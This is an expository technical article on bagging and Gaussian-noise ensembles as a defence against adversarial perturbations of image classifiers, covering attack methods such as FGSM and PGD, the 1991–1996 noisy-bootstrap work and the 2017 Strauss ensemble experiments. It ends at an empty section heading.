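# Bagging with Gaussian noise as a defence against adversarial perturbations

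## Adversarial perturbations, bagging and the idea of defence by vote

Bagging with Gaussian noise builds one classifier out of several. It draws random resamples from one training set, adds a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero) to each, trains a separate classifier on each resample and lets the classifiers vote. The method dates from work on the "noisy bootstrap" in 1991–1996, which aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary new data. Since 2017, researchers have also proposed such ensembles as a defence against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, chosen to make a classifier wrong. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2018) proposed them as a defence that could be used on its own.

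An attacker has to send the same perturbation to every member of the ensemble. If that perturbation exploits a weakness specific to one classifier, the hope is that the others, having learned from different data, will not share the weakness and will outvote the one that fails. Whether this works depends on how far the members share the same errors under attack.

### Perturbations and budgets

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, for an image a long list of pixel values, and returns a label. Given an input with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. A budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$ in a stated norm, and two norms dominate the literature:

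$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon .$$

Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ budget limits the total change, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The same limit allows very different changes under the two norms. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.03 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.7.

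Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, by changing each pixel by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. Their explanation starts from a linear classifier, which scores an input by a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. An attacker who adds the perturbation $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ shifts the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight. The shift grows in proportion to $n$, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

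Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each pixel typically moves the score by $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which is $\sigma m \sqrt{n}$ if all $n$ weights have size $m$. With $\sigma = \varepsilon$, the adversarial perturbation moves the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as the random one. MNIST, the other standard test set in this field, has 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, so the factor there is 28. This is a reason to doubt that training with random noise prepares a classifier for adversarial perturbations.

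### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack within the budget:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\big].$$

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within a given budget. Nobody can try them all, so experimenters run an attack, which searches for a perturbation that causes an error. If the attack finds one, the model is not robust on that input, but if it fails, such a perturbation may still exist. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a defence that only makes the search harder will raise the measured accuracy without improving robust accuracy.

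Three attacks recur in the experiments on ensembles. All of them use the gradient of the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, the quantity that training makes small, where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. The gradient with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction, in a single step:

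$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at each, and clips every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

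Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, starts from a random point within the budget and after each step projects the result onto the nearest allowed point:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big),$$

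with $u$ random and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ the projection. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the projection is the same clipping as in BIM, so what PGD adds is the random start and the option of restarting many times and keeping the worst result.

A network's measured robustness can depend substantially on the choice of attack. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 out of 255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points, and even 45.8% is only the lowest upper bound they found on that accuracy.

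That network was the product of adversarial training, the defence against which others usually have to measure themselves. In one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In practice, each training step attacks the current network with PGD (the inner maximum), then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs (the outer minimum). This reduces accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2% for the same architecture when Mądry and colleagues trained it without perturbations.

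### What the attacker knows

Measured accuracy also depends on how much the evaluator lets the attacker know. A white-box attacker knows every member of the ensemble, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through all of them. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, but can still exploit transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made against one classifier to fool another. The attacker builds a substitute classifier, creates a perturbed input that fools it, and sends that input to the real target.

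Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured transfer between large networks on ImageNet photographs, using a one-step attack closely related to FGSM. Inception v3 mislabelled 69.6% of images perturbed against itself and 43.8% of images perturbed against a sister network, Inception v4. Defence by vote depends on perturbations transferring weakly between ensemble members, which are related to each other much as these two networks are. The drop between the two figures favours voting, but the remaining 43.8% counts against it.

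In the same experiment, another version of Inception v3, adversarially trained with a one-step attack, mislabelled 26.6% of images perturbed against itself but 36.3% of those perturbed against Inception v4. A white-box attacker could use the transferred perturbations too, so the lower figure understates the model's vulnerability. Tramèr and colleagues traced the discrepancy to sharp curvature of the loss near each image, which made the gradient there less useful to an attacker. In this effect, called gradient masking, a defence looks strong because gradient-based attacks fail to find perturbations that exist.

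The remedy is an adaptive attack, one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such experiments, recommends giving the attack access to the full defence from end to end. It also lists signs that an attack is failing, such as many-step attacks doing no better than single-step ones, or accuracy staying above the level of guessing at large perturbation budgets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven published defences, points out that a defence is no more robust if the attacker's search takes ten seconds instead of one. This applies directly to ensembles, because ten members multiply the computation needed for each gradient by about ten.

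### How bagging works

Breiman (1996) introduced bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, in *Bagging Predictors* without considering an attacker. The procedure starts from $n$ labelled training examples and runs as follows.

1. Draw $n$ examples at random from the training set, putting each one back before the next draw. The result is a bootstrap sample, in which some examples appear several times and others not at all.
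2. Train one classifier, a member, on that sample.
3. Repeat with fresh draws until there are $B$ members.
4. Run a new input through all $B$ members and combine their predictions.

The bootstrap samples overlap heavily. A single draw misses a given example with probability $1 - 1/n$, and since the draws are independent, all $n$ of them miss it with probability $(1-1/n)^n$. The expected share of the original examples that appear at least once is therefore

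$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)^{n} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.632 .$$

With ten training examples, a bootstrap sample contains on average 65.1% of them, already close to the limit of about 63.2% for large training sets. On the 60,000 training images of MNIST, each member of the ensemble sees about 37,900 distinct images. Because the samples are independent, about 63.2% of those also appear in any other member's sample, so the members' training data overlap substantially. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that perturbations often transfer even between classifiers whose training sets have no examples in common.

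Bagging helps when the training method is unstable, meaning that a small change in the training data can produce a quite different classifier. Breiman found that bagging 50 decision trees cut the error rate on one simulated data set from 29.1% to 19.3%, and that ten trees cut it to 21.8%. Bagging nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are stable, did not change the error rate, to one decimal place, on any of six data sets. He counted neural networks among the unstable methods, so they are reasonable candidates for bagging.

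Breiman's explanation of why bagging improves accuracy also implies a weakness in using it as a defence. Suppose that, at some input, 60% of all the members one might train would choose the right label and the rest would choose the same wrong one. A single member would be right 60% of the time, while a vote among very many would nearly always be right. But voting amplifies whichever label leads, even if it is wrong. Breiman pointed out that aggregation can make poor classifiers worse, and an attacker tries to make the members poor at one chosen point. If a perturbation lowers the share of correct members from 60% to 40%, a large vote will almost certainly be wrong.

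### Averaging and majority vote

There are two common ways to combine members, and the literature often calls both of them voting. A majority vote counts the label that each member chooses (with more than two labels, the most frequent one wins). Averaging takes the mean of the members' output probabilities and picks the label with the highest mean. Strauss and colleagues, for example, write of a vote but average probabilities. The two can disagree, as with three members and a picture of a stop sign:

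| | Probability of "stop" | Probability of "yield" | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.55 | 0.45 | stop |
| Member B | 0.55 | 0.45 | stop |
| Member C | 0.05 | 0.95 | yield |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.62 | yield |

The majority vote returns "stop", two to one, but averaging returns "yield", because one member that is confidently wrong outweighs two that are only weakly confident in the correct answer. If instead two members are narrowly wrong, at 0.45 for "stop", and the third is right at 0.95, averaging gives the correct answer and the majority vote does not.

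Breiman compared averaging the members' probabilities with counting their predicted labels on every classification problem he worked on, and found virtually identical error rates on ordinary data. That may not hold for attacked inputs, where networks can be confidently wrong. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked on MNIST gave its wrong labels an average confidence of 97.6%. The average probability also changes smoothly with the input, which gives an attacker a useful gradient, whereas the label count changes only when a member switches its label. A naive FGSM attack on the count therefore fails because the gradient is zero almost everywhere, which is another case of gradient masking. The obvious workaround is to attack the average and check the result against the count.

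### Four ingredients

A noisy bagged ensemble can contain four separate things, and a good result for the whole does not show which of them was responsible.

Resampling trains each member on a different set of examples. Each set omits more than a third of the distinct examples, which doesn't help a member on its own, so resampling can help only by making the members differ.

Training noise, by contrast, acts on each member separately and could make even a single classifier more robust, but early evidence was discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one MNIST network with random noise of a fixed size on every pixel and another with uniformly distributed noise, then attacked both with FGSM. The error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise and 17.9% for one trained adversarially. Neither kind of noise was Gaussian, and the strength of the noise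 surely matters, but the cancellation argument applies to Gaussian noise as well.

Adding noise during training produces a fixed function, which a white-box attacker can differentiate like any other. Noise can also be added at prediction time, with a fresh random draw for each input. The classifier's answer is then random unless the defender combines the answers over many draws. This can be done with a single classifier, without an ensemble.

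Finally, voting requires neither resampling nor noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it almost in isolation, using twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed used for weight initialisation and training. FGSM perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations aimed at just one member still gave 87.9%. Transfer between the members was close to complete, and voting provided almost no protection. However, the perturbation budget was large, at a quarter of the full pixel range, and different seeds create little variety, so voting might help more when the members differ more.

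Testing whether resampling supplies that variety requires comparing a bagged ensemble with one of equal size whose members differ only by seed. Testing the effect of training noise requires comparing a single network trained with noise to one trained without it. Comparing a noisy bagged ensemble with one plain network changes the resampling, the noise and the number of networks together, so it can't separate their effects.

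## 1991–1996: noisy bootstrap samples as a way to generalise better

Researchers first combined resampling with Gaussian noise to cope with small data sets. A neural network with many adjustable weights can overfit, meaning that it fits a few dozen training examples almost perfectly but does badly on new ones because it has also learned the quirks of that sample. In the early 1990s researchers addressed overfitting by training on noisy copies of the data and by averaging several predictors. *Bootstrapping with Noise* (Raviv and Intrator, 1996) combined the two methods.

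### Noisy copies for a single network

In *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise* (1991), Koistinen and Holmstrom enlarged a training set with artificial examples. They made each one by picking one of the $n$ original examples at random, adding Gaussian noise of scale $h$ to its input and keeping its label, which amounts to a bootstrap draw followed by noise. They made $10n$ artificial examples and trained a single network on all of them, rather than an ensemble.

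Their classification test had two overlapping classes of points in four dimensions, where even the best possible classifier errs 11.6% of the time. With 44 original examples, a network with 44 adjustable weights had an average error rate of 28.1% when trained on the originals and 18.9% on noisy copies. With 176 originals, the rates were 21.0% and 14.5%. Koistinen and Holmstrom warned against choosing the noise blindly and set its width $h$ by cross-validation, which leaves out part of the data and checks how well the rest predicts it. At $n = 44$, $h$ averaged 0.82 for a class with standard deviation 1 and 1.61 for a class with standard deviation 2, so the noise was nearly as wide as the classes.

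They also worked out what such a network learns. Given unlimited noisy copies and enough flexibility, its output at $x$ approaches a weighted average of the training labels $y_i$,

$$m_h(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\big((x-x_i)/h\big)\, y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\big((x-x_i)/h\big)},$$

where $k$ is the density of the noise. With Gaussian noise the nearest examples count most, and $h$ sets how far their influence reaches. Statisticians already used this formula, under the name kernel regression, without any network. Applied directly to the 44 examples it gave an error rate of 20.1%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the smoothing and little from anything peculiar to neural networks.

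### Small noise as a penalty on slope

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, described the same smoothing in another way, which holds when the noise is small. Take a network with one output $y(x)$ and train it to minimise half the squared difference between that output and a target $t$. Add to each input a random vector $\xi$ whose components are independent, with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$. For small $\xi$ the output is approximately

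$$y(x+\xi) \approx y(x) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \xi_i \xi_j \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}.$$

Now subtract $t$, square, and average over the noise. The terms linear in $\xi$ average to zero, which leaves, to order $\eta^2$,

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big] \approx \frac{1}{2}(y-t)^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (y-t)\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}\right].$$

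(Bishop prints the final term with a further factor of ½, which doesn't affect the result because the term drops out.) The first part is the ordinary training error. The squared derivatives penalise steep slopes. The term with second derivatives is awkward because it has no lower limit.

To dispose of it, Bishop looked at where training ends. Without noise, the best output at $x$ is the average of the targets that occur there, and small noise shifts this optimum only by an amount of order $\eta^2$. Averaged over the targets at $x$, the difference $y - t$ is therefore itself of order $\eta^2$, and the awkward term contributes only at order $\eta^4$. The network that minimises the noisy error is then, to order $\eta^2$, the one that minimises

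$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-t)^2\big] + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

Such a penalty on the size of a function's derivatives is called a Tikhonov regulariser. Its weight is proportional to the variance of the noise, so doubling the standard deviation makes the penalty four times as strong. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, Bishop obtained a similar penalty that divides each squared derivative by $y(1-y)$, so a derivative of a given size is penalised more when the output is close to 0 or 1.

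The result assumes noise small enough to make the higher-order terms negligible, a large data set, and a network flexible enough to reach the average target. Koistinen and Holmstrom used noise nearly as wide as the classes, which is much too large to meet the first assumption, and their kernel formula is the better guide for noise of that size. In 1996 *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* qualified the result by showing that input noise favours smooth outputs but introduces penalty terms that differ from the related ones in ordinary regularisation.

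A gentle slope also limits how far any small perturbation can move the output. Bishop was studying generalisation, however, and his penalty acts on an average over the data, so the slope can still be steep at particular inputs.

### Why averaging helps unstable learners

Breiman began his case for bagging with an ideal that nobody can carry out. Suppose one could collect many independent training sets $\mathcal{L}$ from the same source and train a predictor $\varphi(x,\mathcal{L})$ on each. Write $\varphi_A(x)$ for the average of these predictors. For a fixed input $x$ with numerical target $y$,

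$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{L}}\big[(y-\varphi(x,\mathcal{L}))^2\big] = (y-\varphi_A(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{L}}\big(\varphi(x,\mathcal{L})\big).$$

Averaging predictors trained on different training sets reduces the expected squared error of a single predictor by exactly the variance, which is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Averaging can therefore greatly improve an unstable method, which has a large variance, but barely improves a stable one.

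In practice there is one training set, and bootstrap samples only approximate fresh ones. For a stable method, this approximation can reduce accuracy by more than averaging improves it. Breiman showed this by simulating linear regression with 60 cases and 30 candidate variables, using a procedure that added variables one at a time. Bagging helped when the regression used only the first few variables, whose selection is unstable, except in a setting where the unbagged method was already close to optimal. Regression on nearly all 30 variables is stable, and bagging made its predictions worse.

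Bootstrap samples also overlap, which makes the members' predictions similar. To see how much this matters, let $f_1, \dots, f_B$ be the predictions of $B$ members at one input. Suppose each has variance $v$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, so that the covariance of any pair is $\rho v$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all variances and covariances. There are $B$ variances and $B(B-1)$ ordered pairs, hence

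$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f_b\right) = \frac{1}{B^2}\big[Bv + B(B-1)\rho v\big] = v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\right).$$

If the members are independent, $\rho = 0$ and the variance falls to $v/B$. If they are identical, $\rho = 1$ and averaging does not reduce the variance. For $\rho$ between 0 and 1, adding members shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below $\rho v$.

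O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, proves the equivalent identity for random forests, which are bagged decision trees with extra randomness in how each tree splits the data. The paper also shows that trees trained on entirely separate examples are still similar, because trees grown independently tend to end up with the same rules. If the same holds for other learners, resampling can lower $\rho$ only to a limited extent.

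### The bootstrap ensemble with noise

Raviv and Intrator derived their method from an expansion of the same variance. Adding noise to the training inputs raises $v$, because each network learns from corrupted data, but lowers $\rho$, because the training sets become less alike and the networks settle into different solutions. Raviv and Intrator therefore looked for the noise level that minimises the variance of the average, even if it is larger than any noise already in the data. Their algorithm, the "bootstrap ensemble with noise", runs as follows.

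1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and several candidate values of $\lambda$, the strength of weight decay. Weight decay adds $\lambda \sum w^2$ to the training error, which keeps the network's weights $w$ small.
2. Draw $K$ examples at random with replacement from the $n$ training examples. Raviv and Intrator used $K = 10n$ (they write $N$ for the number of training examples).
3. Add to each drawn input a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Keep its label.
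4. For each $\lambda$, train several networks on such noisy samples.
5. Average the outputs of the networks.
6. Keep the $\lambda$ for which the average predicts best, in cross-validation or on a test set.
7. Try another $\sigma$ and repeat until the prediction stops improving.

Using one value of $\sigma$ for all inputs makes sense when the inputs share a scale, as pixels do. For inputs that measure different things, Raviv and Intrator recommended estimating a separate noise level for each, or at least rescaling all inputs to the same variance first.

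Steps 6 and 7 test the ensemble rather than any single network, and the formula shows why. The table compares three invented cases: no noise, moderate noise and heavy noise.

| Number of members | No noise: $v=1$, $\rho=0.5$ | Moderate noise: $v=1.2$, $\rho=0.3$ | Heavy noise: $v=2$, $\rho=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.444 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

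Moderate noise reduces the variance of a ten-member ensemble from 0.55 to 0.444, although it makes each member 20% more variable. Anyone who tuned the noise on a single network would therefore reject it, and even two members are too few for it to help. Heavy noise is slightly harmful with ten members but would help a very large ensemble, so the best noise level depends on the size of the ensemble.

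Measured values behave similarly. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) compares bagged trees with random forests, which use extra randomness in place of noise. In one simulation with a strong signal, the variance of a single tree rose from 0.52 under bagging to 0.64 in the forest, while the correlation between trees fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The variance of the average halved, from 0.06 to 0.03.

With $K = 10n$, a given training example is missing from a sample with a probability of about $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000, compared with about 37% in ordinary bagging. Every network is therefore trained on practically all the examples, though in somewhat different proportions. Most of the variety in a bootstrap ensemble with noise probably comes from the noise and the random initial weights, and little from resampling. Breiman had tried samples twice the size of the original set, without noise, and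 found no gain in accuracy. Raviv and Intrator could justify larger samples because the noise turns repeated draws of the same example into different inputs.

### Two spirals

Raviv and Intrator's first experiment used an artificial problem with no noise. The data are 194 points in the plane, half on each of two interlocking spirals that wind three times around the origin, and the task is to classify each point by its spiral. This was very hard for neural networks of the time. In earlier work, a network with a single hidden layer of 50 units had failed to fit the data with standard training from random initial weights.

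Raviv and Intrator used smaller networks, with two inputs, 30 hidden units and one output (121 weights), and averaged either 5 or 40 of them. They tried noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.8, and around 0.35 worked best. Without noise, the ensemble of five fitted the training points but did not produce a smooth spiral between them. Moderate noise made the spiral appear, and heavy noise destroyed it.

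A standard deviation of 0.35 is a lot of noise for the two-spirals problem. The formula that generates the data places neighbouring arms of the spirals 1 unit apart, so a point that moves more than half a unit towards either neighbour ends up closer to the wrong class. This happens to about 15% of the noisy copies, which all keep their original labels. These false labels make a single network less accurate. Raviv and Intrator attribute the ensemble's gain to the fact that different false labels affect different networks.

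The clearest spirals came from 40 networks trained with both noise and weight decay. Forty networks gave clearer spirals than five, with or without weight decay, and adding noise improved on weight decay alone. But Raviv and Intrator show only maps of the predicted class over a 100 by 100 grid and give no error rates, so the size of each improvement is unknown.

They repeated the exercise with a generalised additive model, a statistical method that here fitted local straight lines and suited the spirals much better. It has no random initial weights, so the same data always produce the same model and averaging can help only if the training samples differ. The average of ten models, each fitted to a noisy bootstrap sample, again gave a better picture than a single model fitted without noise or resampling, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of noise from the effects of resampling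 and averaging.

### Heart disease

The second half of the paper reports numerical results on a real medical data set of 303 patients in Cleveland, 44% of whom had coronary artery disease. After preprocessing, each patient had 19 inputs, including age, blood pressure and exercise results. Unlike the spirals, this problem turned out to be nearly linear, and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, was already hard to beat. Raviv and Intrator measured errors by nine-fold cross-validation, testing on each ninth of the patients in turn after training on the rest, and averaged five networks for each fold. They repeated the procedure 12 to 20 times with new random weights and new divisions of the patients.

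| Method | Mean error rate |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15.27% ± 0.18 |
| Five averaged networks, no noise | 15.07% ± 0.13 |
| Five averaged networks, noise with standard deviation 0.3 | 14.56% ± 0.22 |

The networks had three hidden units and the best weight decay. The half-point difference between the two network rows is the paper's clearest evidence that noise itself helped. Both rows average five networks, so averaging does not explain the difference. The benefit of noise shrank without weight decay.

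The effect is small, since half a percentage point of 303 patients is between one and two people. Raviv and Intrator report that the difference is statistically significant ($p < 0.025$), but their repetitions reused the same patients, so the test reflects variation in random weights and data splits and cannot show how the method would perform on a new group of patients. They also don't describe a separate test set for choosing the noise level and weight decay, which probably makes the best figure a little optimistic.

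### Noise, resampling or initial weights

Later experiments help to separate the sources of variety. Lee (2000), in *Noisy replication in skewed binary classification*, used noise without bootstrap resampling. For problems where one class is rare, he replaced each rare example with two noisy copies and averaged ten models, each trained with independently drawn noise. He measured performance by ROC area, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen rare case higher than a randomly chosen common one.

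On one simulated data set, with 200 common and 20 rare cases, the ROC area of a small neural network rose from 0.812 to 0.869. For nearest-neighbour classification, which bagging had left unchanged in Breiman's tests, it rose from 0.603 to 0.771. Noise can apparently create variety where resampling does not. Part of the second gain probably arises because a single nearest-neighbour classifier can output only 0 or 1, while an average of ten produces graded scores, which rank cases more finely. The noisy copies made performance slightly worse for logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which are both very stable.

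For deep networks, resampling has mostly reduced accuracy. In *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), an ensemble trained on the full data with different initial weights was more accurate than one trained on different bootstrap samples with the same initial weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) accordingly trains every member on the full training set, so that none loses examples to resampling. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that bagged ensembles did worse in all of its experiments. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) suggests that resampling isn't needed for variety because training from different random starting points already leads networks to quite different solutions.

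Breiman was right that neural networks are unstable, but for large ones, different initial weights seem to give an ensemble enough variety. Bagging adds more, but each network then loses some of the training data. This applies only to accuracy on ordinary inputs. The twelve MNIST networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked also differed only by random seed, and they mostly failed on the same adversarial inputs.

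Researchers still use noise to diversify ensembles. In *Noisy Deep Ensemble*, Sakai, Tsuge and Hasegawa (2025) add it to the weights instead of the inputs, mainly to save time. They train one parent network for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), make ten copies, randomly perturb each copy's weights once, and train each copy for another 50 epochs. This takes 35% of the time needed to train ten networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10, using the ResNet18 architecture and Gaussian noise, the ensemble reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for ten independent networks and 89.7% for one. Using the EfficientNetB0 architecture, it also reached 91.3%, but a single ordinary network reached 91.9%. Sakai and colleagues also tested the ResNet18 ensemble on corrupted images, where it beat a single network at every level of severity, but they did not test it against adversarial attacks.

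### Bias and average error

All the gains from averaging are gains in variance. If $m(x)$ is the ideal prediction at $x$ and $\mathbb{E}f(x)$ the expected prediction of one member, the expected squared error of the ensemble is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}f(x) - m(x)\big)^2 + v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\right).$$

The first term is the squared bias, the error that all members share on average. It doesn't contain $B$, because the average of the members has the same expected value as each member.

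Resampling and noise, by contrast, can change the bias, and often increase it. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes increased bias as a drawback of using bootstrap samples in place of independent data sets. Raviv and Intrator argued that enlarging the samples does not change the bias as long as the noise is symmetric around zero, whereas Lee considered it clear that noise adds bias. The kernel formula supports Lee, since a weighted average over neighbouring examples flattens peaks and fills in troughs even when the weights are symmetric. The added bias can outweigh the reduction in variance, as it did in the random forests mentioned above. Their variance was half that of the bagged trees, but their mean squared error was higher, at 0.377 against 0.343, so their bias must have been larger.

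Breiman, like Raviv and Intrator, claimed that his method lowered average error on new, unaltered data from the same source as the training data. Inputs that every ensemble member gets wrong have little effect on that average if they are rare. None of this work from 1991 to 1996 considered an attacker, who can search for those inputs.

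## 2017: ensembles proposed as a defence on their own

In September 2017 Strauss and colleagues, from a machine learning group at ETAS, part of Bosch, proposed ordinary ensembles as a defence against adversarial perturbations. They were concerned with self-driving cars, where a small perturbation to a camera image could make a network misread a traffic sign. They assumed a white-box attacker and trained their ensembles without any perturbed images. They submitted the paper to ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, and revised it in response to the reviews.

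Other researchers had already tried ensembles of specialists, networks that each handle only some of the classes. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) had shown that an adaptive attacker defeats combinations of weak defences. Goodfellow and colleagues had tested a general ensemble under attack in 2014, with their twelve MNIST networks, although Strauss and colleagues told their reviewers that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this before.

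The case for the defence rested on a rule from the ensemble literature that an ensemble does better than its members if they are accurate, meaning better than random guessing, and diverse, meaning that they make different errors. Strauss and colleagues reported that both conditions held under attack, since they found no small perturbation that pushed most members below guessing. The accuracy condition is weak, because guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time. One of their own attacks cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 11.9%, which still meets the condition. They inferred diversity from the members' different responses to perturbed images and did not measure it.

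### Four kinds of ensemble

Every ensemble had ten networks and chose the label with the highest average probability. In the simplest kind, the networks differed only in their random initial weights. A second kind also varied the architecture slightly, such as by adding filters to one network or a layer to another. In the bagging ensembles, each network was trained on its own bootstrap sample, while in the training-noise ensembles each was trained on the full training set with Gaussian noise added.

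The experiment therefore tested bagging and noise separately, never in the same ensemble. Strauss and colleagues describe the noise only as "small Gaussian noise" and give no standard deviation. The noise reduced the accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images from 79.8% to 71.6%, but on MNIST the loss was only 0.1 points. Without the standard deviation, nobody can repeat the noise experiment exactly or calculate the strength of the slope penalty, of the kind Bishop described, that the noise implies.

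The networks were small, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10. A single ordinary network reached 99.1% accuracy on unaltered MNIST images and 79.8% on CIFAR-10, well below the 95.2% that Mądry and colleagues reported for their CIFAR-10 network in the same year.

Both FGSM and BIM need a gradient, and Strauss and colleagues tried two. "Grad. 1" is the loss gradient of one member, and "Grad. 2" is the mean over all ten:

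$$g_1 = \nabla_x L(\theta_i, x, y), \qquad g_2 = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10} \nabla_x L(\theta_b, x, y).$$

The first version of the paper used the sum instead of the mean. One reviewer objected that this made the attacker's steps ten times too large, but Strauss and colleagues correctly replied that FGSM and BIM use only the sign of the gradient, which is the same for both. Their claim that $g_2$ is the correct gradient for attacking an ensemble is weaker, because the ensemble outputs averaged probabilities and $g_2$ is not the gradient of the loss of those averages.

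### Results under the single-step attack

The table gives percentage accuracy without an attack and under FGSM. The attacker used the network's gradient against the single network and the mean gradient against the ensembles. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, FGSM | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
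|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 99.1 | 37.9 | 79.8 | 17.8 |
| Ten, different initial weights | 99.4 | 45.2 | 84.5 | 33.0 |
| Ten, different architectures | 99.4 | 46.1 | 84.0 | 31.4 |
| Ten, bagging | 99.3 | 57.2 | 84.2 | 35.7 |
| Ten, training noise | 99.2 | 70.4 | 76.9 | 47.1 |

All four ensembles did better than the single network under attack, and the one with training noise did best. Varying the architecture made little difference on either data set.

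The result for different initial weights is hard to reconcile with that of Goodfellow and colleagues. Their ensemble of twelve networks kept only 8.9% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.25, while the ten networks here kept 45.2% at a larger budget of 0.3. Much of this gap comes from the base networks rather than from voting, since a single network kept 10.6% under FGSM in their work and 37.9% here.

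### Separating resampling, noise and the vote

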